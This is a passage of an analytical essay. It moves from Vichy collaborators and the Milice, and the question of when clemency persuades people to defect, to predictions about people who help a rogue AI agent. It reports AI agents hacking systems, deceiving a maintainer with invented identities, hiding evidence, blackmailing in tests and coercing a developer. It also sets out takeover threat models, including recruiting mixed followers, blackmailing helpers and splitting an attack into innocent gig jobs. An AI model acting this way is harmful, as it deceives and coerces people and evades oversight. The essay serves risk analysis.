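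Pucheu was a tailor's son who had risen in the steel industry. In the 1930s he brought industrialists' money to Doriot's party, which he left in 1938. As Vichy's interior minister from the summer of 1941 to April 1942, he directed the repression of the Resistance. In October 1941 the Germans shot nearly a hundred hostages, most of them at Châteaubriant, Nantes and Bordeaux. Grémy (2016), in *Les sondages clandestins de la Résistance*, writes that Pucheu helped choose the hostages, which Pucheu denied.

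By the autumn of 1942 Pucheu had decided that Vichy should change sides. He testified that in October he urged Pétain to open talks with the American chargé d'affaires without Laval's knowledge, and then went to Lyon to put himself under the orders of General Henri Giraud, who had escaped from a German prison. Giraud confirmed in court that they had met and agreed that Germany was certain to lose. *The Pucheu Case and "Free France"* (Sorel, 1944), a Trotskyist article contemptuous of everyone involved, includes both statements. According to *France*, Time's report on the trial, supporters of de Gaulle also testified to Pucheu's change of heart and cited papers from de Gaulle's own office.

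So Pucheu's change was probably real, but he had also noticed who was winning. An offer of clemency should have appealed to a man like him.

After the Allied landings, Pucheu went to Spain. Giraud, who by then commanded the French forces in North Africa, promised him safe passage and a place in a fighting unit if he kept out of politics. Pucheu had some reason to trust the promise. Giraud's army had gone back to war against Germany without renouncing Pétain, and many of its officers had served Vichy. Pucheu reached Casablanca in May 1943, expecting to serve as a reserve officer.

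Instead, according to Grémy, Giraud had Pucheu arrested. In June Giraud and de Gaulle became joint presidents of the new committee in Algiers. In September the committee decided to prosecute Vichy's ministers for treason. By November de Gaulle was its only president, and Giraud no longer had the power to keep his promise. It is also unclear how much Giraud had promised. A safe conduct protects a traveller on his journey, and Pucheu may have mistaken it for a pardon.

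The military court sat on seven days between 4 and 11 March 1944, according to EHRI's archive entry *procès Pucheu*. *Most Hated Man in France on Trial*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, records that Pucheu denied the court's right to try him. Giraud asked the judges to wait until France was free. The prosecutor, General Pierre Weiss, argued that the enemy had profited from Pucheu's actions. Pucheu replied that most Frenchmen had followed Pétain while they thought he served France, and asked whether they were all traitors. The judges took an hour to sentence him to death.

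A higher court refused Pucheu a new trial, and de Gaulle refused to pardon him. Time's *La Comédie Est Finie!* reports that Pucheu turned down a blindfold and himself gave the order to fire. De Gaulle admired how Pucheu had behaved and regretted letting him die, but thought it politically necessary. The Resistance in France had demanded Pucheu's death, and de Gaulle's authority depended on its support.

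According to Sorel, the prosecutor dropped the charge about the hostages, and the judges acquitted Pucheu of arbitrary arrests. Sorel took this as approval of Pucheu's repression of the workers, but a likelier reason is that the witnesses and documents were in occupied France. The judges convicted Pucheu of inciting French servicemen to serve Germany and of dealing with Germany as a minister. A Vichy minister who had harmed no hostages could therefore take little comfort from the verdict, since he had probably dealt with Germany too.

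### Others who crossed in time

Pucheu's fate was not typical of Vichy officials who changed sides. Marcel Peyrouton preceded him as interior minister in 1940 and 1941, and had signed Vichy's first statute against the Jews. In January 1943 he became governor-general of Algeria with American support. De Gaulle's committee arrested him that December, but he was tried only after the war, and a French court acquitted him in 1948.

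General Louis Koeltz fared even better after changing sides. According to newspapers cited in Wambach's *Vichy in Baden-Baden*, a study of the French officials who governed part of Germany after the war, he ordered French troops to fire on the Americans landing in North Africa in November 1942. He then led French troops against the Germans in Tunisia. Two years later de Gaulle put him in charge of the mission preparing the French occupation of Germany.

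Koeltz changed sides within days of the landings and had troops to bring with him. Pucheu arrived six months later, alone, when the Free French no longer needed former ministers. Peyrouton had left the interior ministry before the worst of the repression and was lucky to be tried late. A well-informed collaborator could have concluded from these cases that he could cross over safely if he went early and had something to offer, but by the time Pucheu died, it was too late to go early.

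### How people in France read the execution

Between 26 April and 15 May 1944, a secret Resistance polling service asked 432 people in occupied France whether they approved of Pucheu's execution, which had taken place only weeks earlier, and 60 per cent did. Max Barioux, a former intelligence agent, ran the service. Its interviewers brought up his questions in ordinary conversation, so people did not know they were taking part.

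According to the poll's own report, *Le procès Pucheu* (1944), 91 per cent of Resistance members approved, compared with 58 per cent of Resistance sympathisers and 33 per cent of neutrals. Only 44 per cent of civil servants approved, and the report suggests that they felt more or less directly threatened. Approval was higher among employers (63 per cent) and members of the professions (64 per cent), who had less to fear from a purge of the state.

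Some of the neutrals had themselves been involved in collaboration. The report lists their typical objections: the execution could cause trouble after the war, Pucheu had only obeyed his superiors, and it discouraged others like him from changing sides. This is the most direct evidence that compromised people took his death as a warning against doing so. But they also had an interest in arguing for leniency, and the report does not give their number. The 21 interviewers were mostly well educated and probably asked people they knew, so the sample probably included few francs-gardes.

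The men at the top had expected the same fate long before Pucheu was executed. In November 1942, when Pucheu was still free, Laval told a colleague that if Germany lost, de Gaulle would return with 80 or 90 per cent of the French behind him, and "I will be hanged". Pucheu's execution can only have confirmed Laval's fear.

Darnand responded to the trials in Algiers by taking hostages. According to a history of the Resistance that Grémy quotes, Darnand seized relatives of leading figures on de Gaulle's side, including those of General Georges Catroux and François de Menthon, who was responsible for justice in Algiers. The Germans regularly deported prisoners from Compiègne and needed no special reason to deport about 1,800 in late April, though the same history presents that deportation as revenge for Pucheu's execution.

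Darnand's use of hostages suggests that he cared about the trials and thought he could stop them. His threats may have influenced the public. In the same poll, 75 per cent wanted to postpone further executions in North Africa until the liberation of France, mostly to protect innocent people from reprisals. But a firing squad in Algiers still shot Pierre Cristofini on 3 May. He was an officer who had helped to raise a French unit to fight the Allies in Tunisia.

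Any effect on ordinary miliciens is harder to see. Enrolments recorded in the Paris court files rose most in March and April 1944, the weeks of Pucheu's trial and execution, so his death did not put new recruits off. Some members still changed sides that summer. Jean Darvoy joined a Resistance group that knew nothing about his past, which was safer than relying on anyone's promise.

### Darnand's talk of going over

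The evidence that Darnand considered joining the Free French is thin. It consists mainly of Vinen's statement, in the passage at Far Outliers, that shortly before joining the SS Darnand "seems to have talked about the possibility". This doesn't show that he asked for terms, and it is unclear whom he spoke to, whether word of it reached London or Algiers, and whether anyone there replied.

The story is believable, given his war record and the fact that some SOL leaders joined the Resistance. But he told different people different things, as when he persuaded Célérier de Sanois to stay in the SOL. He may have talked about the Free French to reassure the anti-German men around him, or to frighten Laval into giving him weapons.

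If Darnand was serious about changing sides, there are several likely reasons why he didn't. De Gaulle would not have armed the Milice, and many résistants would have refused to serve beside him. Pucheu was also under arrest in Morocco by that summer. If Darnand knew this, he had reason to distrust promises from North Africa months before Pucheu's trial. No evidence shows which of these reasons was decisive, or whether he pursued the idea far enough for any of them to matter.

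Darnand joined the SS, but not because he misjudged French opinion. On 17 September 1943, about six weeks after the date usually given for his oath to Hitler, he, Déat, Luchaire and two others presented a plan to the German authorities. They wrote in it that most French people expected an American victory very soon, and that nine-tenths of them were passive accomplices of Germany's enemies.

Clemency for Darnand would have been much easier for de Gaulle to grant in the summer of 1943 than a year later. The Milice had few weapons and had not yet committed its best-known murders. It might have broken up if he had left, since its members' real loyalty was to him, though the Germans would probably have looked for another chief, and Doriot was available. By the summer of 1944 a pardon would have had to cover the murders of the Basches and Jean Zay, as well as the courts martial, and it is hard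 to imagine the Resistance accepting one.

### Exile, trials and amnesties in later wars

Research on more recent wars gives a better idea of whether threats of punishment keep leaders fighting. Daniel Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018) studied when rulers go into exile, the traditional way out for a losing dictator. It compared rulers responsible for mass atrocities with other rulers, before and after British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in 1998. Before the arrest, the two groups were about equally likely to flee abroad. Afterwards, the rulers responsible for atrocities were about six times less likely to do so than the others.

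This is roughly what we would expect if collaborators grew more extreme because their crimes left them no way back. When exile became less safe for guilty rulers, fewer of them chose it, although there is no reason to think their beliefs had changed. They had seen the danger in the case of Charles Taylor of Liberia, who gave up power in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over three years later, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. But Krcmaric's comparison covers a small number of guilty rulers, and other things also changed after 1998.

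In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), Alyssa Prorok asked whether fighting was less likely to end once the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity, became involved. She studied every pair of a government and a rebel group that fought each other between 2002 and 2013, and tried to correct for the court's tendency to act in the worst wars. She found that the court's involvement made an end to the fighting less likely when leaders faced little threat of punishment at home. The effect shrank as that threat grew.

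In France, Darnand faced death at the hands of his countrymen, so another threat would have added little. A promise from outsiders would probably have meant little to him either, because the Americans could have offered to spare his life but could not have protected him in France once it was free.

Evidence on amnesties is less encouraging for supporters of clemency. In *Deals with the Devil?* (2018), Geoff Dancy studied the amnesties that governments had enacted in civil wars since 1946. Those issued during the fighting did not help to end it, but those issued afterwards helped to keep the peace. Amnesties worked better as part of a peace agreement, and those that covered serious human rights abuses had no visible benefit. But Dancy measured whether wars ended, and an amnesty can persuade thousands of people to leave a war without ending it.

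Uganda's amnesty, for example, reached rank-and-file members of the Lord's Resistance Army but not its leader, Joseph Kony. A 2000 law offered amnesty to rebels who stopped fighting, and by 2012 about 26,000 people had received it, roughly half of them from Kony's group. Many of those who left had been abducted as children and needed little persuading, so these figures overstate the offer's effect. Kony fought on. The International Criminal Court announced a warrant for his arrest in 2005, and in 2008 he failed to sign a peace agreement after demanding that the court drop the case. He was still at large in September 2025, when the court held a hearing on the charges without him.

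Studies of armed groups that change sides point to other motives. Lee Seymour, in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* (2014), found that factions in Sudan often switched to get money, weapons and help against local rivals. Darnand's turn to the SS looks similar. Sabine Otto argues in *The Grass Is Always Greener?* (2018) that groups founded on an ideology are less likely to switch than others, which supports the view that belief keeps people from changing sides. The Sudanese government was willing to pay almost any armed group to join it, but De Gaulle had no use for the Milice, so even a faction ready to switch would have had trouble finding a side that would accept it.

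### The objections to clemency

The simplest objection to clemency is that it wrongs the victims. For example, Wambach describes how the French government moved compromised prefects, the state's chief representatives in the departments, to posts in occupied Germany, where the public in France would not see them. The interior minister, Adrien Tixier, reportedly said he sent to Germany everyone who bothered him in Paris.

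One of them was Maurice Sabatier, who had been regional prefect at Bordeaux while trains took about 1,600 Jews from there to the camps. The commission that examined his record did not ask about the deportations. He became the second most senior official in the French administration at Baden-Baden, and few people raised the deportations until his former subordinate, Maurice Papon, faced charges decades later.

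This leniency might have been justified if it had been promised in 1943, when it could have persuaded officials to stop helping the Germans. The quiet postings they received in 1945 came too late to affect what they had done.

A second objection is that people will join or stay longer if they expect to be forgiven. A young man could take the Milice's pay and its exemption from labour in Germany, then leave on the last safe day. The objection is reasonable, but there is little sign that this happened in France. People joined in the spring of 1944 even though no amnesty was on offer and BBC broadcasts were promising that they would be shot.

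The usual way to discourage people from waiting to accept a pardon is to set a deadline. The forged letters that drove many members in the Haute-Garonne to resign in the autumn of 1943 were a crude test of this, but they threatened people without offering a pardon, and resigning was still easy. A deadline in July 1944, when many chiefs no longer let anyone resign, would have punished some members who could not leave.

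Getting people to leave also has a drawback. An offer of clemency that drew off the half-hearted would have helped the regional chief behind those letters, who wanted to be rid of them. With fewer men, the remaining group could have done less, but each man might have been more dangerous.

Of the objections, Pucheu's case best supports the third, that nobody will believe the promise. How far someone must believe it depends on his alternatives. In the earlier example, the known killer expected to lose 94.5 by staying and 100 by defecting. Suppose Algiers now offers him a prison term that he counts as a loss of 40, and *q* is the chance that it keeps its word. He then expects to lose 40*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 60*q*, by defecting.

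| His alternative | Loss he expects from it | How likely the promise must be to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Staying, with a 5% chance of German victory | 94.5 | More than 9% |
| Staying, with a 50% chance of German victory | 45 | More than 92% |
| Hiding, with an even chance of never being found | 50 | More than 83% |

Late in the war, even a doubtful promise of clemency might have persuaded collaborators to stop fighting, though those with a good hiding place would still have chosen to hide, as men like Touvier did. In early 1943, when clemency would have saved the most lives, a collaborator would have needed to be almost certain of receiving it before he quit.

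Promises are more believable when the people who make them will still hold power later and when keeping them is not too unpopular. Giraud's met neither condition. Keeping a promise is less unpopular if its terms exclude the worst crimes, because fewer victims will demand that the government break it. Such terms also fit Dancy's finding that amnesties for serious abuses bring no visible benefit.

Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the crime also give someone who has not yet killed a reason not to start. If the milder offence of national unworthiness had existed in the spring of 1944 and the BBC had announced it, more people with clean records might have stayed at home. Jurors in Lyon soon distinguished between lesser and more serious crimes anyway, so the announcement would have been fairly accurate.

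Of the three replies, the evidence best supports excluding the worst crimes, though it comes from wars very different from the occupation of France. The case for graded penalties rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence, and the case for deadlines is the weakest. Any terms of this kind would have excluded Darnand, Lécussan and Touvier by 1944. The terms might have left these leaders with fewer men to command, but would have given them no reason to stop.

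## What this predicts for people who have already helped an AI

An AI agent is a program that can act on its own, for example by browsing the web, running code or paying for things. Suppose someone has given an agent passwords, money or physical help, knowing or half-knowing that it would use them against other people. Then people discover what the agent is doing, and its developers or the authorities seem likely to stop it. Like the French collaborators, the helper can leave, change sides, stay or escalate, though leaving may only mean ignoring the agent's messages.

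### Who the helpers might be

Believers would help because they wanted the AI to succeed. Some might share its aims, while others might be attached to it, as some people already are to companion chatbots. Miliciens whose real loyalty was to Darnand are probably the closest parallel to the second group.

Some people would help an AI for money, like the men who joined the Milice for its wages. Others would be deceived and learn only later what they had been part of, like the Flemish workers who thought they were going to factory jobs in Poland and ended up in the SS. Others would help because the AI could expose something about them. The occupation offers fewer parallels for this kind of blackmail, since Milice chiefs mostly threatened their own men with prison or worse, not with exposure.

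People could move from one group to another. For example, a deceived contractor who learns the truth and keeps taking the money becomes a paid helper, and the AI could then blackmail him over it.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a speculative forum post whose author admits to being very uncertain, describes a hypothetical AI that gathers this kind of mixed following. The AI is good at influencing people but can't yet seize power safely, so it builds a movement and gives each part a different message. It gives its devotees something like a religion, talks to more sceptical people about partnership and prosperity, and tells the most cynical that it will win anyway, so they may as well help. If the history of the occupation is a guide, the cynics would leave first, because their reason for helping disappears once the AI looks likely to lose.

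No case of a person knowingly helping an AI pursue its own aims against other people seems to be publicly documented. In the well-known incidents of 2026, AI agents reportedly broke into computer systems without help from anyone inside. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI system had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* adds an incident from June, in which an OpenAI agent researching health spending broke into an Australian government website.

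Two other cases come close. In 2021 a chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, but the judge found that he had intended to kill her before discussing it with the chatbot. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, but it was helping people rather than being helped by them.

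### An agent that tried to get help

The clearest attempt by an AI to get strangers to help it came in July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, along with access to the real internet. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

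In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to get other people to run files it sent them. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it only in an isolated environment.

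So nobody became a helper, although AISI says it came close to happening in several cases. The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and an error in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. It is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

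If the maintainer had approved the code, he would have been a deceived helper. He would have had every reason to report it once he found out, since he would have been careless at worst. His position would have been much harder if he had noticed something wrong, approved it anyway and then kept quiet.

### Five predictions

The French evidence suggests five predictions about people like him. All of them could be wrong, and the table lists what would count against each.

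| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Most helpers leave early if they can | Helpers who are free to leave mostly stay after the AI's exposure |
| News that the AI is losing moves lightly involved helpers but not deeply involved ones | Both groups leave at about the same rate |
| One harsh penalty for everyone removes the reason to stop | Helpers stop just as often under a uniform penalty as under graded ones |
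| Those who remain are few and more dangerous | The remaining helpers do no more harm per person than the original group did |
| Small first acts matter because they close exits | People who did one small favour can leave as easily as people who did nothing |

The first prediction has the best support. Most of the Toulouse region's miliciens never joined the retreat, and many of those who did slipped away on the road. But many chiefs were refusing resignations by then, so membership counts are weak evidence of who wanted to stay. A count of an AI's remaining helpers would have the same problem.

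The evidence for the second is more mixed. Jean Darvoy had helped arrest two résistants but still escaped by reaching a city where nobody knew him. Himmler had far more to answer for and still tried to make a deal. Deeply involved people may therefore respond to a safe place or a believable offer even when bad news alone does not move them. A good test would compare their reactions to each.

The third rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, since de Gaulle's side never offered the Milice graded penalties in time to test them.

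The fourth prediction follows from selection, which probably made the Milice harsher. If selection has the same effect on an AI's helpers, a fall in their number would not show that the danger had fallen as much. The danger also depends on what each helper can access, so a half-hearted administrator with the right password could do more harm than a hundred devoted followers without it.

The fifth is only partly right about France. Many people signed a card, attended a few meetings and left without much trouble. Others were trapped by a further step, such as moving into barracks or taking part in a killing. A small act seems to trap a person only if it makes him dependent or leaves evidence that can ruin him.

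Researchers could test some of this before any real AI takeover attempt by studying money mules, who pass on stolen funds for criminals they have often met only online. Some mules believe they have a normal job, some know what they are doing, and some are threatened when they try to stop. American authorities have sent warning letters to thousands of mules and prosecuted far fewer, so researchers should be able to find out who stops after a warning. In several respects, that would be a better guide to how an AI's helpers would behave than the Milice, although most mules work for ordinary thieves and not for a cause they believe in.

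### Persuading each helper separately

Collaborationist radio had to broadcast the same appeal to everyone. An AI can talk with each person separately and address their particular doubts, and there is now good evidence that such conversations are persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

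The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Participants were also bad at telling true claims from false ones, and the two were about equally persuasive.

In the fourth experiment the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

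This makes people more likely to start helping an AI and, while the conversation continues, to keep helping it. But the effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants to rate their opinions again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments did so, usually about ten months after the chat. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the humans on donations.

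An AI that relied on persuasion to keep its helpers would therefore probably have to keep talking to them. Shutting it down would end those conversations, whereas a milicien at Ulm still had his chief and his chaplain after France was lost. However, the participants were volunteers giving their views on policy to a stranger, and the most anyone asked of them was a pound. The study can't show whether an AI could persuade someone to betray his employer, or whether he would then drift back to his old opinions as easily.

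### Blackmail and proof

A milicien's crimes prevented him from returning to ordinary life only if people knew about them. An AI could keep a record of every message, payment and file a helper had sent it, and could threaten to expose him. The threat would give him a reason to keep helping for as long as he thought obeying would keep the secret.

AI models have made such threats in tests. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which a model managed a fictional company's email. In one, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that its earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, the figure for Claude Opus 4. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

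That zero may be weak evidence in the case of Haiku 4.5. In a document published with the model and quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports that the model's output often mentioned being in a test. The company therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. It also concedes that its checks can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

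The executive in the blackmail tests was fictional, so the tests also can't show whether a real person would have given in, which matters most here. The models were trying to avoid a shutdown, which is different from forcing someone to work for them over months.

A real agent has since tried to coerce someone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent could embarrass him, but it lacked the hold it would have had over someone who had already helped it.

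Lynch and colleagues also ran simulations to look for dangerous behaviour in newer models. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. In another set, a fictional company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created company records in a way that could hide evidence against him in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some runs GPT-5.5 instead acted against the founder, passing information from his laptop to his lawyer or investors. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would go wrong, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such things would happen in ordinary use.

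They do suggest that a helper could not count on an AI to keep his secrets. It might expose him unprompted, or change the records to make him look guiltier than he was.

Proof of what a helper did could also make him want the AI to lose. A known killer in the Milice could expect nothing good from a German defeat, but a blackmailed helper might be free of his blackmailer if the AI disappeared along with its files. If he expected investigators to find the files, he would have a reason to keep the AI running, or to go to the investigators before they found them.

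Records could help some people too. After the Liberation, thousands of defendants claimed that they had joined the Milice under pressure or without knowing what it was, and courts often had no way to check. An authentic transcript could show that a contractor had believed he was working for a delivery company. Good records therefore give deceived helpers a reason to come forward, while making it much harder for willing ones to hide.

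### Working alone

An AI's helpers might never meet, and they would have no barracks, uniform, or squad that would despise them for leaving. This is a strong reason to expect them to leave early, particularly if comradeship brought so many of Krukenberg's men to Berlin. A helper working from home would also keep his own job and friends, so he could stop without losing his food and shelter, whereas a milicien who quit in Germany would have lost both.

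Isolation can also make it harder to quit. The miliciens of Laplume resigned together, which must have been easier than resigning alone. Claude Bassier left because his father found out and ordered him to. If a person's family doesn't know he is helping an AI, they can't tell him to stop, and if he has been lonely for a long time, the AI may be the company he would miss most.

An AI could also invent comrades for a helper. The agent in the British test used several false identities on one maintainer, and an AI could use the same method to make a helper believe that other people were taking the same risks. He might then keep working for the AI because he felt loyal to a group that did not exist. If he discovered the trick, he would probably leave faster than he would over any news about the AI's prospects.

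The lack of a refuge matters mainly to people who are deeply involved. Several thousand miliciens could flee across the Rhine, which delayed their punishment and may have saved some of their lives. A losing AI has no refuge like Ulm to offer. Its most compromised helpers would have to hide on their own or negotiate, and some might decide that their only protection was to keep the AI running.

### What an AI's promises are worth

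Germany had some reason to look after Frenchmen because it needed them, but an AI that had won might need nobody. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, but that a human leader with enough capable and loyal AI systems could replace all of them after seizing power, including his closest allies. An AI that had taken power for itself would be under no more pressure than that leader to keep its word.

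Lightly involved helpers will probably leave much sooner if they expect to gain nothing from the AI's promises. In the earlier numerical example, a minor member who stood to gain 10 from victory would stay as long as he thought the chance of victory was above 60 per cent. If he expected to gain nothing, he would stay only if he thought it was above 90 per cent.

Without the prize, the known killer still has reason to stay. He expects to lose 95 by staying, up from 94.5, but 100 by defecting. He would defect only if he thought his own side's victory would hurt him at least as much as the punishment. An AI's victory might hurt its helpers that much if the AI was dangerous to everyone, and explaining that danger to them could then do more good than telling them the AI was losing.

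The argument works only on people who are thinking about the future. Most of the Milice's practical attractions were immediate, such as a wage and an exemption from labour in Germany. An AI could also pay for each task on delivery, so its helpers wouldn't need to trust its promises about the future. Helpers who act out of belief might not want a reward at all.

### Not knowing whom they serve

A milicien knew which side he was on, but someone working for an AI may think he is running errands for a small business. The platform RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for physical jobs, such as delivering things, photographing places or attending meetings, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026).

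The article describes a legal paper in which Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp imagines an AI agent dividing a terrorist attack into small, lawful jobs. One contractor buys a backpack, another rents storage and a third visits the venue, and none of them knows enough to be guilty. English law calls such people innocent agents and treats the planner as the criminal. But an AI is not a legal person, so there may be no planner to prosecute.

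Krook examined 20 combinations of actors and situations. He found that one, in which a user deliberately prompts an AI to commit a crime, led directly to criminal liability. Ten led to liability only if the person had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge, recklessness or wilful ignorance. The other nine led to no liability.

People who helped an AI unknowingly should be strongly inclined to leave once they learn the truth. A contractor in this position has no loyalty to the AI, and if he stops at once he may have committed no crime. But if he guesses what is going on and accepts another job in the following days, he may become liable, and the AI will then have evidence against him. The law also gives him a perverse incentive not to ask questions, though wilful ignorance may not protect him.

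The second prediction is also harder to apply to people who don't know they work for an AI, because news that the AI is about to be shut down can't influence them. A public warning would reach more of these people if it described the jobs and the false company names instead of the model.

### A model of people who hope the other side wins

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) is an early attempt to model this kind of behaviour mathematically. The paper is about why people whose livelihoods AI threatens fail to unite against the companies and others who favour replacing them. It does not model people who help a rogue AI, but part of the reasoning applies to them too.

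Two movements fight a series of battles, and the movement that wants to limit AI has a better chance if its members unite. Uniting costs each member *c* now. If his movement wins, he receives a benefit *b* in every later period. He values the future less than the present, at a discount rate *r*, so all those benefits together are worth *b*/(*e*<sup>*r*</sup> − 1) to him today. If unity would raise the chance of winning by Δ*q*, he refuses to unite when

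Δ*q* × *b*/(*e*<sup>*r*</sup> − 1) < *c*.

Park and Tegmark call a member "collaborationist" if his *b* is negative, meaning he expects to be better off if the other side wins. The left side is then below zero, so he always refuses, even if uniting required no sacrifice. They use the word more broadly than historians of France do, since it covers a man who only expects to be paid as well as one who believes in the cause.

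A "defeatist" wants his own side to win but thinks the other side is too strong. Suppose the opposing movement is united and twice as strong as his own, which has split into two parts. By the model's formula, uniting would raise his side's chance from about 24 to 33 per cent. If winning is worth 20 to him and uniting costs 1, the expected gain of 1.9 exceeds the cost, so he joins. If he believes the other side is twenty times as strong, he thinks uniting would raise the chance only from 2.5 to 4.8 per cent. The expected gain is then about 0.45, which is less than the cost, so he stays out.

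The defeatist can therefore come back if he learns that the AI is weaker than he thought, but the collaborationist won't, because his *b* is still negative. This resembles the second of the five predictions, though the reason is different. In the model, people differ only in what they want or expect, while deeply involved miliciens also differed in what they had done.

The model doesn't account for past acts. It includes what a person loses by joining his own side, but no punishment for having helped the other, so it can't represent someone who no longer hopes for an AI victory but still sees no way back. Adding the penalties for staying and defecting would be a natural next step. The model would also have to allow for blackmail, because a blackmailed helper may want the AI to lose and still work for it.

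### What the law offers someone who comes forward

Present whistleblower laws mostly protect people from their employers. They offer much less to a person who has committed a crime himself.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks. Its special protections cover only staff whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, which leaves out most of the people an AI might recruit. It also does not grant immunity from prosecution. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The directive can protect someone from liability for how he obtained the information he reports, unless he committed a separate crime to get it. It does not excuse his part in the wrongdoing he reports.

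American financial regulators pay for useful tips, and an implicated person can sometimes collect. But under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, informants get no amnesty, and a conviction connected with the reported offence rules out a payment. In a tax case, Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told American authorities how the bank had helped clients evade tax. Prosecutors said that he had concealed his own part, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In 2012 the tax authorities paid him $104 million for the same information.

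Fear of exposure would also not give blackmailed helpers a defence of duress under English law, which requires a threat of death or serious injury. A court could still take that fear into account in sentencing, but a frightened person is unlikely to risk prison in the hope of leniency.

It is also uncertain how much prosecutors would focus on helpers. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested in September 2026 that the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes, the Los Angeles Times reports. Security officials take a wider view. The official American definition of an insider threat includes people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the definition to AI models themselves. Such a broad definition is sensible for finding leaks, but using it to decide whom to punish would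 repeat the BBC's mistake of treating every milicien alike.

Competition law comes closer to what an implicated helper would need. Since 1993 the United States has guaranteed immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, if it meets certain conditions. Its employees can also be covered if they admit their part and cooperate. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Such a rule might work well on an AI's helpers, because people who don't know one another can't agree to keep quiet, and each would worry that somebody else had already confessed. But it would do little for the second helper to come forward, and it would be hard to justify for someone who had killed.
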